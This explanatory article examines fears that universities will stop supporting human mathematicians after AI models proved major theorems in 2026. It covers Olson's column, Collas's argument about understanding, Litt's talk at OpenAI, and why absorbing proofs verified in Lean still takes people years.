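# Fears that universities will stop supporting human mathematicians as AI produces proofs

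## What is the fear, and where does it come from?

Between May and November 2026, AI models settled a series of mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. Mathematicians and journalists have argued since then about the profession's future. One worry is that if software can supply theorems, universities, which employ most researchers in pure mathematics, might stop paying people for the slower work of understanding them.

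Parmy Olson, a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, described this fear in a column that the Taipei Times reprinted on 18 August 2026. Olson wrote that AI might need a few hours to produce a proof, while people can need years to absorb a new result. For Olson, the risk that AI replaces mathematicians is smaller than the risk that "universities stop supporting the slow, human work that helps them grasp those truths". Bloomberg had run the column on 13 August as "Math's AI Crisis Has a Lesson For the Rest of Us", according to the reference list of *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a companion paper by Benjamin Collas, a mathematician whom Olson quotes.

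Daniel Litt described a similar danger at a meeting of about 40 mathematicians that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held in San Francisco early that month, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). Olson does not mention the meeting, and the column and the talk seem to have separate origins, since Collas dates the conversation with Olson to the end of July. Olson argues from incentives: academics live by "publish or perish", papers work as a kind of currency, and AI is devaluing that currency. Olson does not name any university that has cut a post or a grant because of AI, and largely leaves readers to infer how devalued papers would lead to lost support.

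### Three fears that people run together

The fear of replacement is that AI will do research better than people can and leave them nothing to discover. It had reached the newspapers by June, when Johnson (2026) wrote in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that some people saw an existential threat to the academic discipline. The occasion was First Proof, a test for which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems, and seven passed. In July Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student in pure mathematics, published an essay, quoted by Olson, about a "spiritual crisis" over losing the most meaningful part of the work. Hampshire thought mathematicians were becoming spectators. A professor with a secure salary could feel that loss as strongly as a student.

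Another fear is that correct proofs might accumulate while fewer and fewer people could explain them. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, told The Washington Post that mathematics is about understanding results as well as proving them, and that a proof nobody understands does not enter the literature. Reporters at Coda Story spoke to more than a dozen mathematicians and heard the worry that nobody will be left to understand machine-made mathematics or vouch for it.

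Olson's fear is about budgets. It would come true if universities offered fewer mathematics posts or cut research time, the part of a professor's paid hours meant for research.

Any one of these three fears could come true without the others. A university short of students could close its mathematics department even if AI had proved nothing. A well-funded department could lose its understanding of the subject if its members used AI to write more papers and stopped reading one another's. And AI could outdo every living mathematician but explain its proofs so well that more people understood mathematics than before. People usually join the fears into a causal chain, in which AI outdoes mathematicians, so universities stop paying them, so understanding dies out. Litt's worst case roughly follows this chain. But each link needs its own evidence, and a list of theorems proved by AI doesn't show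 what universities will do with their budgets.

Another fear is that funding will be redirected rather than withdrawn. The essay *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (August 2026) predicts that the market forces of applied mathematics will end up appropriating pure mathematics. It calls the result a "neo-Babylonian era", in which mathematics is once again inseparable from its uses. Some mathematicians would keep their salaries in such an era but might lose the freedom to choose their questions.

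### Proofs and the people who write them

A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a mathematical statement must be true. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers by showing that any finite list of primes is incomplete. Multiplying the primes on the list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list must be missing at least one prime.

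A theorem is a statement that has a proof, while a conjecture is one that mathematicians believe but no one has proved. Someone may eventually prove a conjecture or refute it with a counterexample, a single case in which it fails. The phrase "AI-generated proof" covers both proofs and counterexamples found mostly by an AI model.

Research mathematicians spend much of their working week on lectures, students and committees. They spend the hours left for research reading other people's papers, working through examples and trying arguments that mostly fail. Some of their most valuable work is deciding which questions are worth asking and which definitions will make them easier to think about, though this produces no theorem. When they prove a result, they usually present it in seminars, send it to a few experts and post it online as a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Referees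 then read it for a journal. Other people find shorter arguments, teach the result in lecture courses and use it in their own proofs. This whole process, by which people come to understand, simplify, teach and build on a result, is called absorption.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer has to do the checking. Lean is the most popular language for this among mathematicians. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, the large library of already verified mathematics that comes with it. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but AI models can now do much of it, a process called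 autoformalization.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the language, gives an example. Two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem assert that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and every *n* of at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows the language would spot the mistake at once, but in harder cases the definitions behind a statement run to thousands of lines, and somebody has to read them.

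### What AI proved in 2026

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics* dates the start of the turmoil to mid-May. The turmoil included six announcements, the first three of which came before Olson's column.

- 20 May: OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly 1 apart.
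- 20 July: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about which polynomial maps another polynomial map can undo, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credit the model Claude Fable with work leading to it.
- 1 August: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave new results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.
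- 8 September: OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a "blowup" in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported.
- 6 October: OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).
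- 20 November: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the primes, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the next day.

Olson's "few hours" fits some of these results better than others. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes agents took up to 88 hours. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated, expert-guided effort. That is still a short time for a problem that had been open for more than 160 years.

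Checking has sped up too. According to Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, Claude Fable found the Jacobian counterexample on the afternoon of Sunday 19 July, and someone had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. People still have to do some of the work. OpenAI released roughly 290 results with Lean code in October, and Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

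Mathematicians have no comparable record of absorbing proofs quickly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper in English. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most have yet to learn why.

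### The argument in premises

The companion paper gives the fullest reasoning behind Olson's sentence. Collas works at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Kyoto and leads an international network of about 120 researchers, and so has an interest in how institutions fund mathematics. Collas also disclaims any expertise in economics. Both facts are relevant when assessing the paper's claims about what institutions will do, though neither makes the argument wrong.

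Collas starts from a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems, and wrote that understanding is what they produce. Collas agrees and calls theorems the "residue" of the work. In this view, a theorem is valuable as a means of passing on a capacity to think, which each reader has to rebuild because understanding can't be copied from one person to another the way a proof can.

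Institutions know how to pay for the residue, through grants, publication counts and teaching, because it can be counted. In a table comparing the residue with the product, Collas lists what pays for understanding as "Nothing, directly". AI did not create this confusion, but it has "called the bluff", a phrase Olson borrows from Collas, because it can produce the residue in bulk.

The damage would come from breaking a loop that Collas describes. Understanding suggests where to look, looking yields theorems and counterexamples, and people read, explain and teach these, which gives them a new understanding of where to look next. AI is now strong at the stage that yields theorems. If nobody reads and explains the results, the loop breaks, and the field accumulates them without learning from them. Collas calls this unpaid work an externality, meaning a cost that one party creates and another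 bears. AI companies announce proofs, and researchers spend years working to understand them at someone else's expense.

Set out in steps, the argument is as follows. Premises 3 and 6 are implicit in both texts, and the conclusion needs them.

1. The product of mathematics is understanding that people share. Theorems and proofs are its residue.
2. Institutions pay for what they can count, such as papers and courses. They pay for understanding only indirectly.
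3. This arrangement used to support understanding well enough, because nobody could produce new proofs without understanding a good deal of mathematics.
4. AI can now produce proofs quickly and cheaply, whether or not any person understands them.
5. Absorption is still slow, and only people who practise mathematics can do it.
6. An institution that can get proofs cheaply elsewhere will stop paying the people who used to supply them.

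The fear is that unless institutions change what they fund, they will stop supporting the people who work to understand mathematics, and shared understanding will shrink even as the number of theorems grows.

Premise 1 is a value judgement, and no survey or experiment could settle it. An engineer who needs a theorem may care only that it is true. But the argument still works with a weaker premise, that understanding is one of the things worth paying for, and few mathematicians would dispute that.

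The claim that institutions do not pay for understanding is open to question. Collas counts courses and credentials as residue, along with theorems, and remarks that mathematicians "sell teaching as the justification" for their funding. But a university that pays for teaching has to hire people who understand the subject, and AI-produced proofs do not obviously reduce the number of students who need calculus. Governments also value mathematics. Collas cites a 2019 report from Japan's economy and education ministries that named the country's top three scientific priorities as "mathematics, mathematics, and mathematics". The report also raised, but did not answer, the question of what kind of "management or social system" would suit an age that depended so heavily on the subject. British estimates put the economic value of the mathematical sciences at £495 billion in 2023. Collas objects that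 such studies measure the activity that mathematics makes possible, not the value of the understanding itself.

OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text by which companies price the use of their models) for its ten results cost roughly $2,000 in total. Collas, who in one footnote takes this as the price of each result, asks how many failed attempts went uncounted and cites an estimate of $200–500 million for developing each version of a frontier model. These objections are fair, but for a university deciding what to buy, the relevant figure is the price of one more proof, which is small whether the $2,000 covers all ten results or only one.

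Unlike the column, Collas allows that AI may speed up part of absorption. A doctoral student with an AI tool can test an intuition in a few afternoons instead of months, so each person may reach the frontier sooner. But on this account, AI does not speed up the deliberation by which a whole field agrees on what a result means and where it belongs. The people who deliberate must also keep doing research, or they lose the ability to judge. Collas calls this ability "absorptive capacity", a term from economics for an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge, which it has only if it does research of its own.

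The remaining prediction, that institutions will stop paying, matters most to the fear and has the least evidence behind it. Collas's nearest precedent is Thurston's early career. As a graduate student, Thurston proved a run of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped taking it up. The papers were daunting to outsiders, and newcomers saw little credit left to win, though Thurston thought interesting questions remained. So theorems proved quickly enough can drive people out of a field, even without AI. But in Thurston's account, people left because they no longer wanted to work in the field, not because anyone withdrew funding, so the episode supports the fear about understanding much better than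 the fear about budgets.

The economics that Collas cites also gives a reason to doubt the prediction. A review of the evidence by the economists A. J. Salter and B. R. Martin found that publicly funded basic research benefits society through six channels, including published knowledge and trained people. Collas asks what will happen to the return if the results are free and the people have no funding. But a funder who has read the same review has a reason to keep paying for people when theorems become cheap to produce. The paper does not investigate whether universities and governments reason this way.

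Collas predicts less than Olson's sentence might suggest. He treats the outcome as a decision that is still open, and warns that institutions may see the work of understanding "routed away, defunded, traded for what can be counted". Routing is a separate danger from defunding, because a department could keep all its posts while its young researchers spent their days cleaning up machine proofs or labelling them as interesting, tasks that Collas thinks train no judgement. Collas expects the decision to show in budget lines, in what committees agree to count and in the positions offered to people starting out. Researchers could use budget lines to test Olson's version of the fear, but to detect routing they would have to look at what the people in those positions do.

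## What did Daniel Litt tell the meeting at OpenAI, and what did he ask of mathematicians?

Daniel Litt teaches mathematics at the University of Toronto. His talk at OpenAI's meeting, "The End of Mathematics", describes a future in which AI is better at mathematics than any human, but the subject stalls because mathematicians keep rewarding one another for the wrong things.

### The meeting

The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, reported that the company had planned the daylong event for months. The meeting was off the record (Schneier, 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*), so outsiders know about it only from what participants have since published or told reporters. Michael Harris, a mathematician and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* that the only concrete thing he knew about the meeting was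 that Litt had spoken and posted his slides.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician on OpenAI's research staff, organised the meeting with Jacob Tsimerman. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported that Tsimerman had received a Fields Medal in July and announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The meeting's premise was that AI will become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics, meaning reliably better than the best human mathematicians. In *The End of Mathematics*, a written version of the talk dated 11 August, Litt (2026) explains that the participants did not debate this premise, so that they could have a productive discussion.

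OpenAI, the host, sells AI, and in August people could reasonably dispute the meeting's premise. Schneier argued that month that AI models were "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians, and that their successes so far were either counterexamples or known techniques applied where no expert had thought to use them. None had needed an extensive new theory, but Schneier guessed that AI would get past this limit "sooner rather than later". By 4 December, Braverman (2026) could list proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the ordinary Riemann hypothesis as a special case, among recent AI results in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. For proving theorems, the premise now looks much safer than it did when the meeting adopted it. But Litt wrote in September that AI was arguably still worse than people at building theories and asking good questions.

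"In terms of what the community of mathematicians wants, there's not consensus," Tsimerman told The Washington Post, adding that the meeting's aim had been more to hold a dialogue than to do any particular thing. Bryna Kra, who attended, had helped organise the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 open letter that asks researchers to use AI responsibly and has more than 3,000 signatures.

Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought AI companies had chosen mathematics as a proxy for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence. "Maybe we're just the canaries in the coal mine," Sutherland said. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he had made the same comparison before the meeting, over coffee at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July.

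Bubeck said that the participants discussed several futures besides Litt's. Mathematics might become more like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work together on one problem. It might become more like physics, with researchers gathering immense resources for the hardest problems and AI models taking the place of particle accelerators. It might become more like museum curation, where AI makes the discoveries and people pick from them. Or perhaps mathematicians should consider moving into AI safety, as Tsimerman had been urging people to do since winning the medal.

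These futures would support very different numbers of mathematicians. A software project can employ hundreds of people, but a museum needs only a few curators for a large collection. If mathematics came to resemble physics, a university's role would depend on whether it could afford time on the equivalent of a particle accelerator. The Washington Post's account does not mention who would pay for any of these futures.

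### The talk, year by year

Litt had been a sceptic at first. In March 2025 he mocked inflated predictions about AI on social media, and the discussion led to a well-known bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by the time Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* profiled him on 10 August 2026.

Bubeck had asked Litt to describe the future that everyone present would like to avoid, in which humans are "mathematically disempowered". Tsimerman advised him to put detail ahead of correctness, and Litt joked that he had certainly managed to put correctness second. He told the audience that his story imagined what might happen if certain existing trends continued, and was not a prediction.

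Litt began his story in 2026 with data, including a graph of the number of combinatorics papers posted each week since late 2021 to arXiv, the site where mathematicians share preprints. The number has risen dramatically, and other fields show a similar but milder rise. Litt said the extra work included some striking results, but it was less clear how much of it was correct or interesting, or whether anyone was engaging with it. The graph does not measure any of these things or separate papers that relied on AI from the rest.

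Another graph showed falling activity on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians ask and answer research questions. The decline began before AI was any good at mathematics, as people moved their conversations to Discord and similar services, but Litt thinks AI is probably a large part of the reason for the fall since the beginning of 2025. He was struck that answers had fallen along with questions. If people were only taking their easier questions to a chatbot, the experts on the site might have had more time for the old, hard ones. Litt looked for an increase in answers to older questions but could not find one, or any other statistic he could present as good news.

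He also described a new kind of waste, in which groups duplicate each other's results. Three groups had almost simultaneously produced very similar proofs of Feige's conjecture in probability theory. Under the conjecture, the sum of *n* independent, non-negative random quantities, each with an average of at most 1, has at least a 1/*e* chance (about 37%) of being less than *n* + 1. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found the proof. An internal OpenAI model also reproduced Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after Levent Alpöge had posted it, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's recent results.

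Anyone can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by direct calculation, so finding it again adds almost nothing, whereas repeating a result in an experimental science makes it more trustworthy. Litt estimates that the marginal value of such rediscoveries to mathematics is roughly the cost of the tokens, plus the information that existing models can solve the problem.

For 2027, Litt discussed careers. Universities and mathematicians try to encourage good science by rewarding people who write papers, prove theorems and settle conjectures. Litt said these outputs are now "mispriced". When a paper took months of expert work, a hiring committee could treat it as a sign of its author's expertise. If a model can write the paper in an afternoon, the committee can no longer learn much about the author from it, but may still reward it.

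Under those rules, Litt thinks the dominant strategy for a successful career, at least in the medium term, is "playing the slot machine for conjectures". A dominant strategy is one that works best whatever everyone else does. Playing the slot machine means prompting a model repeatedly until it returns a proof. The user doesn't even have to choose the conjecture, because OpenAI's coding agent Codex can pick one, try to settle it and check the work. Someone who cares about correctness could produce several short papers a day this way, and Litt said that some people already do. The author gains no expertise, and often nobody, including the author, reads the paper.

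Litt repeated the point in a later interview with the venture capital firm a16z, applying it to postdocs looking for a permanent job. He said their best strategy is to produce many papers that perhaps prove old conjectures. A postdoc who instead spends a year learning a difficult subject competes for the same jobs with far fewer publications.

The method already worked outside academia. In July a start-up founder, Dmitry Rybin, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows and prodded it to continue whenever it failed. Rybin told The Washington Post that he checked and tweeted the resulting counterexample while watching a movie with friends. In October OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and got full or partial solutions to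 372. The paper estimates, very roughly, that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. A success rate of about 9% is excellent for someone who can try thousands of problems, though it would be poor for someone with a year to spend on just one.

The same incentives discourage mathematicians from discussing unfinished work. Litt said that models can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, and that some AI results have a "last mile" flavour, finishing a problem after other people have done deep work on it. Suppose a mathematician has the main idea for a proof but expects to need six more months for the details. A seminar used to be a good place to get help, since few listeners could have finished the proof before the speaker. Now someone in the audience can give the idea to a model and post the finished proof first. As long as the credit goes to whoever finishes, staying quiet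 is safer, but everyone learns less if everyone does it. Several colleagues had told Litt that they were no longer willing to discuss work in progress for this reason.

That evidence is anecdotal, but Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, described the same danger independently. Willison (2026) quoted him on 9 September, the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao wrote that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" it. Researchers may therefore have reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

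Mathematicians rewarded whoever reached a result first before AI models existed. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published in April, Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of his last slide at a conference. He had already left academia to found a company and had no time to write out a proof, so he hoped that a young mathematician would do it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write the proof. An AI company that announces a theorem and moves on could have the same effect.

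Some of what Litt predicts for 2028 is good news. Autoformalization becomes cheap and effective, and people use it to find and repair many gaps and errors in the literature. Litt also expects models to be able to check whether a formal statement matches the intended one, a task that many say will still require people.

Litt is concerned about the reasoning behind theorems. He had already seen two cases in which a formal version differed from the English text in ways readers might not notice. Mathematicians could then trust the statements of past theorems but lose confidence in the ideas behind them. For example, someone who wanted to use a lemma from a paper would know that the main theorem was true but might not know whether the lemma was. Translating the formal proof back into ordinary language would help, but Litt says this is costly and slow.

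Parts of this stage arrived two years early. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. The Xena blog later counted mismatches in the statements, which Litt was less worried about. So far, people have had to find these mismatches.

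In Litt's scenario, models begin in 2029 to do everything mathematicians do now, including building theories and proposing and settling conjectures. The profession still rewards papers. Human mathematicians practise a kind of "lab science" with AI agents, perhaps directing computing power to questions that interest them. Litt asks who is engaging with all this work, and how anyone is training the next generation.

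### How progress could stall when AI is superhuman

Litt (2026) summarises the talk in *A beginning for mathematics*, an essay published on 14 September. He described a gloomy future in which the design of institutions stalls human understanding of mathematics and "possibly even mathematical progress in the abstract". The claim about human understanding is much easier to defend than the claim about progress.

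Human understanding could stall no matter how good the models were. In Litt's scenario, someone who spends a month absorbing other people's results falls behind someone who spends it prompting. Mathematicians also stop discussing unfinished work, so students hear less about where new ideas come from. Better models make this worse because they increase the rewards of prompting but not of reading. The assumption that most needs support is that hiring committees would keep counting papers for years after everyone knew how easy they had become to produce.

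The reason mathematics itself would stall is less clear. If the models of 2029 can build theories and ask good questions, they could presumably continue without a human audience. One possible reason they might not, from the 2026 part of the talk, is that different companies' models, and the people using them, keep solving the same problems. Tao gives another when he warns that people are using up the supply of fruitful open problems as if it were a non-renewable resource. Both difficulties would ease if AI became good at finding new questions, which the scenario assumes it does. So the claim that mathematics itself would stall needs a further assumption, such as that people still decide how computing power is used but can no longer choose well.

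Litt's September essay argues that proving theorems cannot be the whole goal of mathematics. A computer could derive theorems from the axioms for ever with no attention to their meaning, and nobody would call that a success. He then supposes that the machine is very clever, understands its results and explains them beautifully. It would give people answers they value, he says, but "would not, in itself, produce human understanding of those answers". Someone who cares only about results might be content for that understanding to reside in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but Litt finds the idea unsatisfying. Bubeck, of OpenAI, said that mathematics is interesting only insofar as mathematicians learn from it. By that standard, mathematics would no longer be making progress in the future Litt describes, however many theorems machines proved.

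Harris objected instead that the slides reflected Silicon Valley's dim view of human aspirations, and he did not find them helpful in working out what will happen to human mathematics. He told readers they could safely ignore the scenario unless it answered certain critical questions, including who would build and run a superhuman mathematics machine, how they would power it, and why they would want it.

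Litt treats more capable AI as almost inevitable. In September he explained that, whatever mathematicians think of the AI companies, they need a plan that does not rely on the technology going away. Critics who think mathematicians could still slow the technology down will find this too passive, but the problem with incentives would remain even if AI improved no further, because today's models can already produce enough papers to fill a list of publications.

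### The call to act

"It's important we actually do something," Litt said, according to The Washington Post. The article doesn't say explicitly whether he said this to the 40 people at the meeting or to the reporter, but he probably said it to the reporter. The meeting was off the record, so a reporter would have had difficulty quoting from it. The quotation also comes after the description of the talk, as part of Litt's own opinion that the extreme outcome is unlikely and that mathematicians urgently need to adapt.

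Litt told the newspaper that there was "a chance" of a world with no high-quality mathematics research, in which human expertise is totally lost, but he considers that outcome unlikely. In September he wrote that he expects mathematicians to avoid the gloomy future, but that it is "plausibly the default" if academic mathematics does not adapt. These statements are consistent if he thinks mathematicians will probably adapt.

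Litt does not say in the quotation what that something is. In the September essay, he proposes concrete changes to institutions, but first he rejects some tempting responses. One is to defend existing arrangements, such as journals, peer review and mathematicians' role as gatekeepers. He thinks people have focused too much on these, including in some of his own earlier writing. He would rather protect what the arrangements were for, and his examples are learning seminars, chance conversations that spark an idea, and students who knock on a professor's door to talk about mathematics.

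He also advises against rewarding people for being good at whatever AI currently does badly. A department could decide to promote its best expositors, for example, because models still explain their proofs poorly. But models improve faster than universities change their rules, so the criteria might be out of date by the time anyone agreed on them. Litt would plan for models that can do everything, and adjust later if they turn out to have lasting weaknesses.

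Litt says his proposals assume only that people can increasingly produce mathematical text without understanding the mathematics, so mathematicians can act on them without accepting the meeting's stronger premise. The weaker premise is already true, and even Schneier, who doubted that AI was close to matching experienced mathematicians, could accept it.

### Litt's worry and Olson's

Litt's point that papers and theorems are wrongly valued is nearly the same as Parmy Olson's about a devalued currency. Both see human understanding as the thing at risk and, like Collas, leave the outcome open.

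Olson and Litt differ over what the institutions do wrong. Olson fears budget cuts, but in Litt's account of 2027 no budgets are cut. Universities keep hiring, and they choose people for their long lists of AI-generated papers. The Washington Post's summary makes the talk sound closer to the column, because it describes AI producing so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. In Litt's own text, the damage comes earlier, while universities still employ those experts.

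The difference affects who could prevent the harm. If the danger is that universities will withdraw money, mathematicians can only try to persuade deans, ministers and funding agencies. But they can do much themselves to change what their profession rewards, because, as Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) explains, a university typically pays a researcher's salary but largely defers to the researcher's own community on what the work is worth. Mathematicians referee the papers, write the letters of recommendation and sit on the hiring committees, which is presumably why Litt addresses his call to them and not to university presidents.

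Litt's scenario could lead to Olson's. A university defers to mathematicians because it trusts them to tell good work from bad. If they spent several years recommending people whose papers nobody had read, administrators might stop deferring to them and judge the work themselves, perhaps by its cost.

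## Why does it take years to understand a proof that AI finds in hours?

Olson is comparing two different jobs: finding a proof, which takes a model hours, and everything that comes afterwards, which may take people years. Some of that later work is now almost as fast as finding the proof, but some has hardly sped up.

### What people do with a new proof

Terence Tao divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, according to *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, the student Panidapu's account of a symposium at Stanford in May. Generation and verification suit machines because they share the clear goal of settling whether a statement is true. Tao called digestion "subjective and human-paced".

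Absorbing a proof means verifying and digesting it, which takes several steps. People check the proof and find its key idea, the one or two moves among pages of routine argument that make the proof possible. They then simplify the proof, connect it to other mathematics, teach it and reuse it. These steps don't always happen in that order, since a lecturer may find a simplification only while preparing to teach the proof.

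Lean has changed checking the most. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which mathematicians can't personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. A formal proof removes much of that dependence. Taylor now offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

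Even so, checking leaves people with work to do. The start-up Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the writer of the Xena post had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Running the code can also be difficult. The same writer's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

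Lean does much less to supply the key idea. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", well enough to work out the result again from its central idea. If someone claims that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard can reject the answer without a calculator, because two odd numbers never multiply to an even one. A calculator would also expose the mistake, but it wouldn't give that reason. A formal proof is more like the calculator, because it contains every step but doesn't mark the one that matters.

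Writing a formal proof can teach the person who writes it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, spent much of 2019 "obsessed" with the proof of one of his own theorems, according to slides on the Lean (2026) website. He still had small doubts in 2020, when he challenged others to formalise it. In *Lean*, de Moura quotes him calling the software "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". People did that formalisation largely by hand, finishing in 2022, and learned the argument as they went, which nobody has to do when a model writes the code overnight.

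One formal proof can import another even if nobody understands either, but code is only worth importing if it is general and well organised. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the slow work of making it so "canonization". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think Anthropic's 13 million lines of code probably have little ongoing value (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the code could be valuable only for what others might build with it.

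### Three results that people took in quickly

OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture on 20 May. At the same time, nine mathematicians released a human-written version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They had started before the announcement. OpenAI staff had asked Litt, one of the nine, to check the argument because he knew some of the number theory in it.

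The key idea extends a 1946 construction by Erdős, who put the *n* points in a square grid. Each grid point can stand for a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Two points are √*m* apart when their difference *a* + *bi* satisfies *a*² + *b*² = *m*. So if *m* is a sum of two squares in many ways, the distance √*m* occurs many times, and rescaling the grid makes that distance 1. The model replaced these numbers with an endless sequence of larger number systems and projected them back onto the plane.

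The human version is simpler. The model used several prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw after reading its proof that one was enough. In the worked example that Alon and colleagues give, the number of unit distances grows like *n* to a power that exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is just enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin's paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raised the power to 1.014114, and by 27 May Senger (2026) was citing the new figure in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Senger had been stuck on a related question since 2021 and published his notes because the AI result had revived interest. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) records that people were still trying to improve the number in June. By then *Beyond the Library* (2026) had also reported a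 formal proof, 14,831 lines long, that assumed two older theorems without proving them.

The Jacobian counterexample was easier still to check, and a patient student could do it with a pencil. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Claude's map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it.

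Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, was not satisfied. "One can check out that it's correct," he told Roytburg, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

Mathematicians explained Claude's counterexample within days. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the counterexample to 19 July, an infinite family of similar ones by Gallagher to 20 July, an exposition by Tao to 21 July and a geometric explanation by Speyer to 23 July. Speyer's explanation starts from tangent lines. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a map that takes a tangent line and a position along it to the point of the plane at that position reaches each outside point twice. For the cubic curve behind Claude's example, the corresponding map reaches a typical point three times.

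This map alone does not refute the conjecture, because its determinant is zero along the curve, where tangent lines merge and the map folds. Adding a third variable allows a change of coordinates that cancels the zero and pushes the fold to infinity. The resulting map has no fold anywhere but still sends three points to the same point. This explanation is a story in Mathew's sense, because a reader who remembers the tangent lines could rebuild the example.

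By 30 July, Gao had extended the method to every dimension above two, with help from Claude on the proofs and the writing. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gave another method, which began when a former student of the author pointed out by phone that one component of Claude's map factorises. In November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) was still working out the map's structure. The two-dimensional case remains open.

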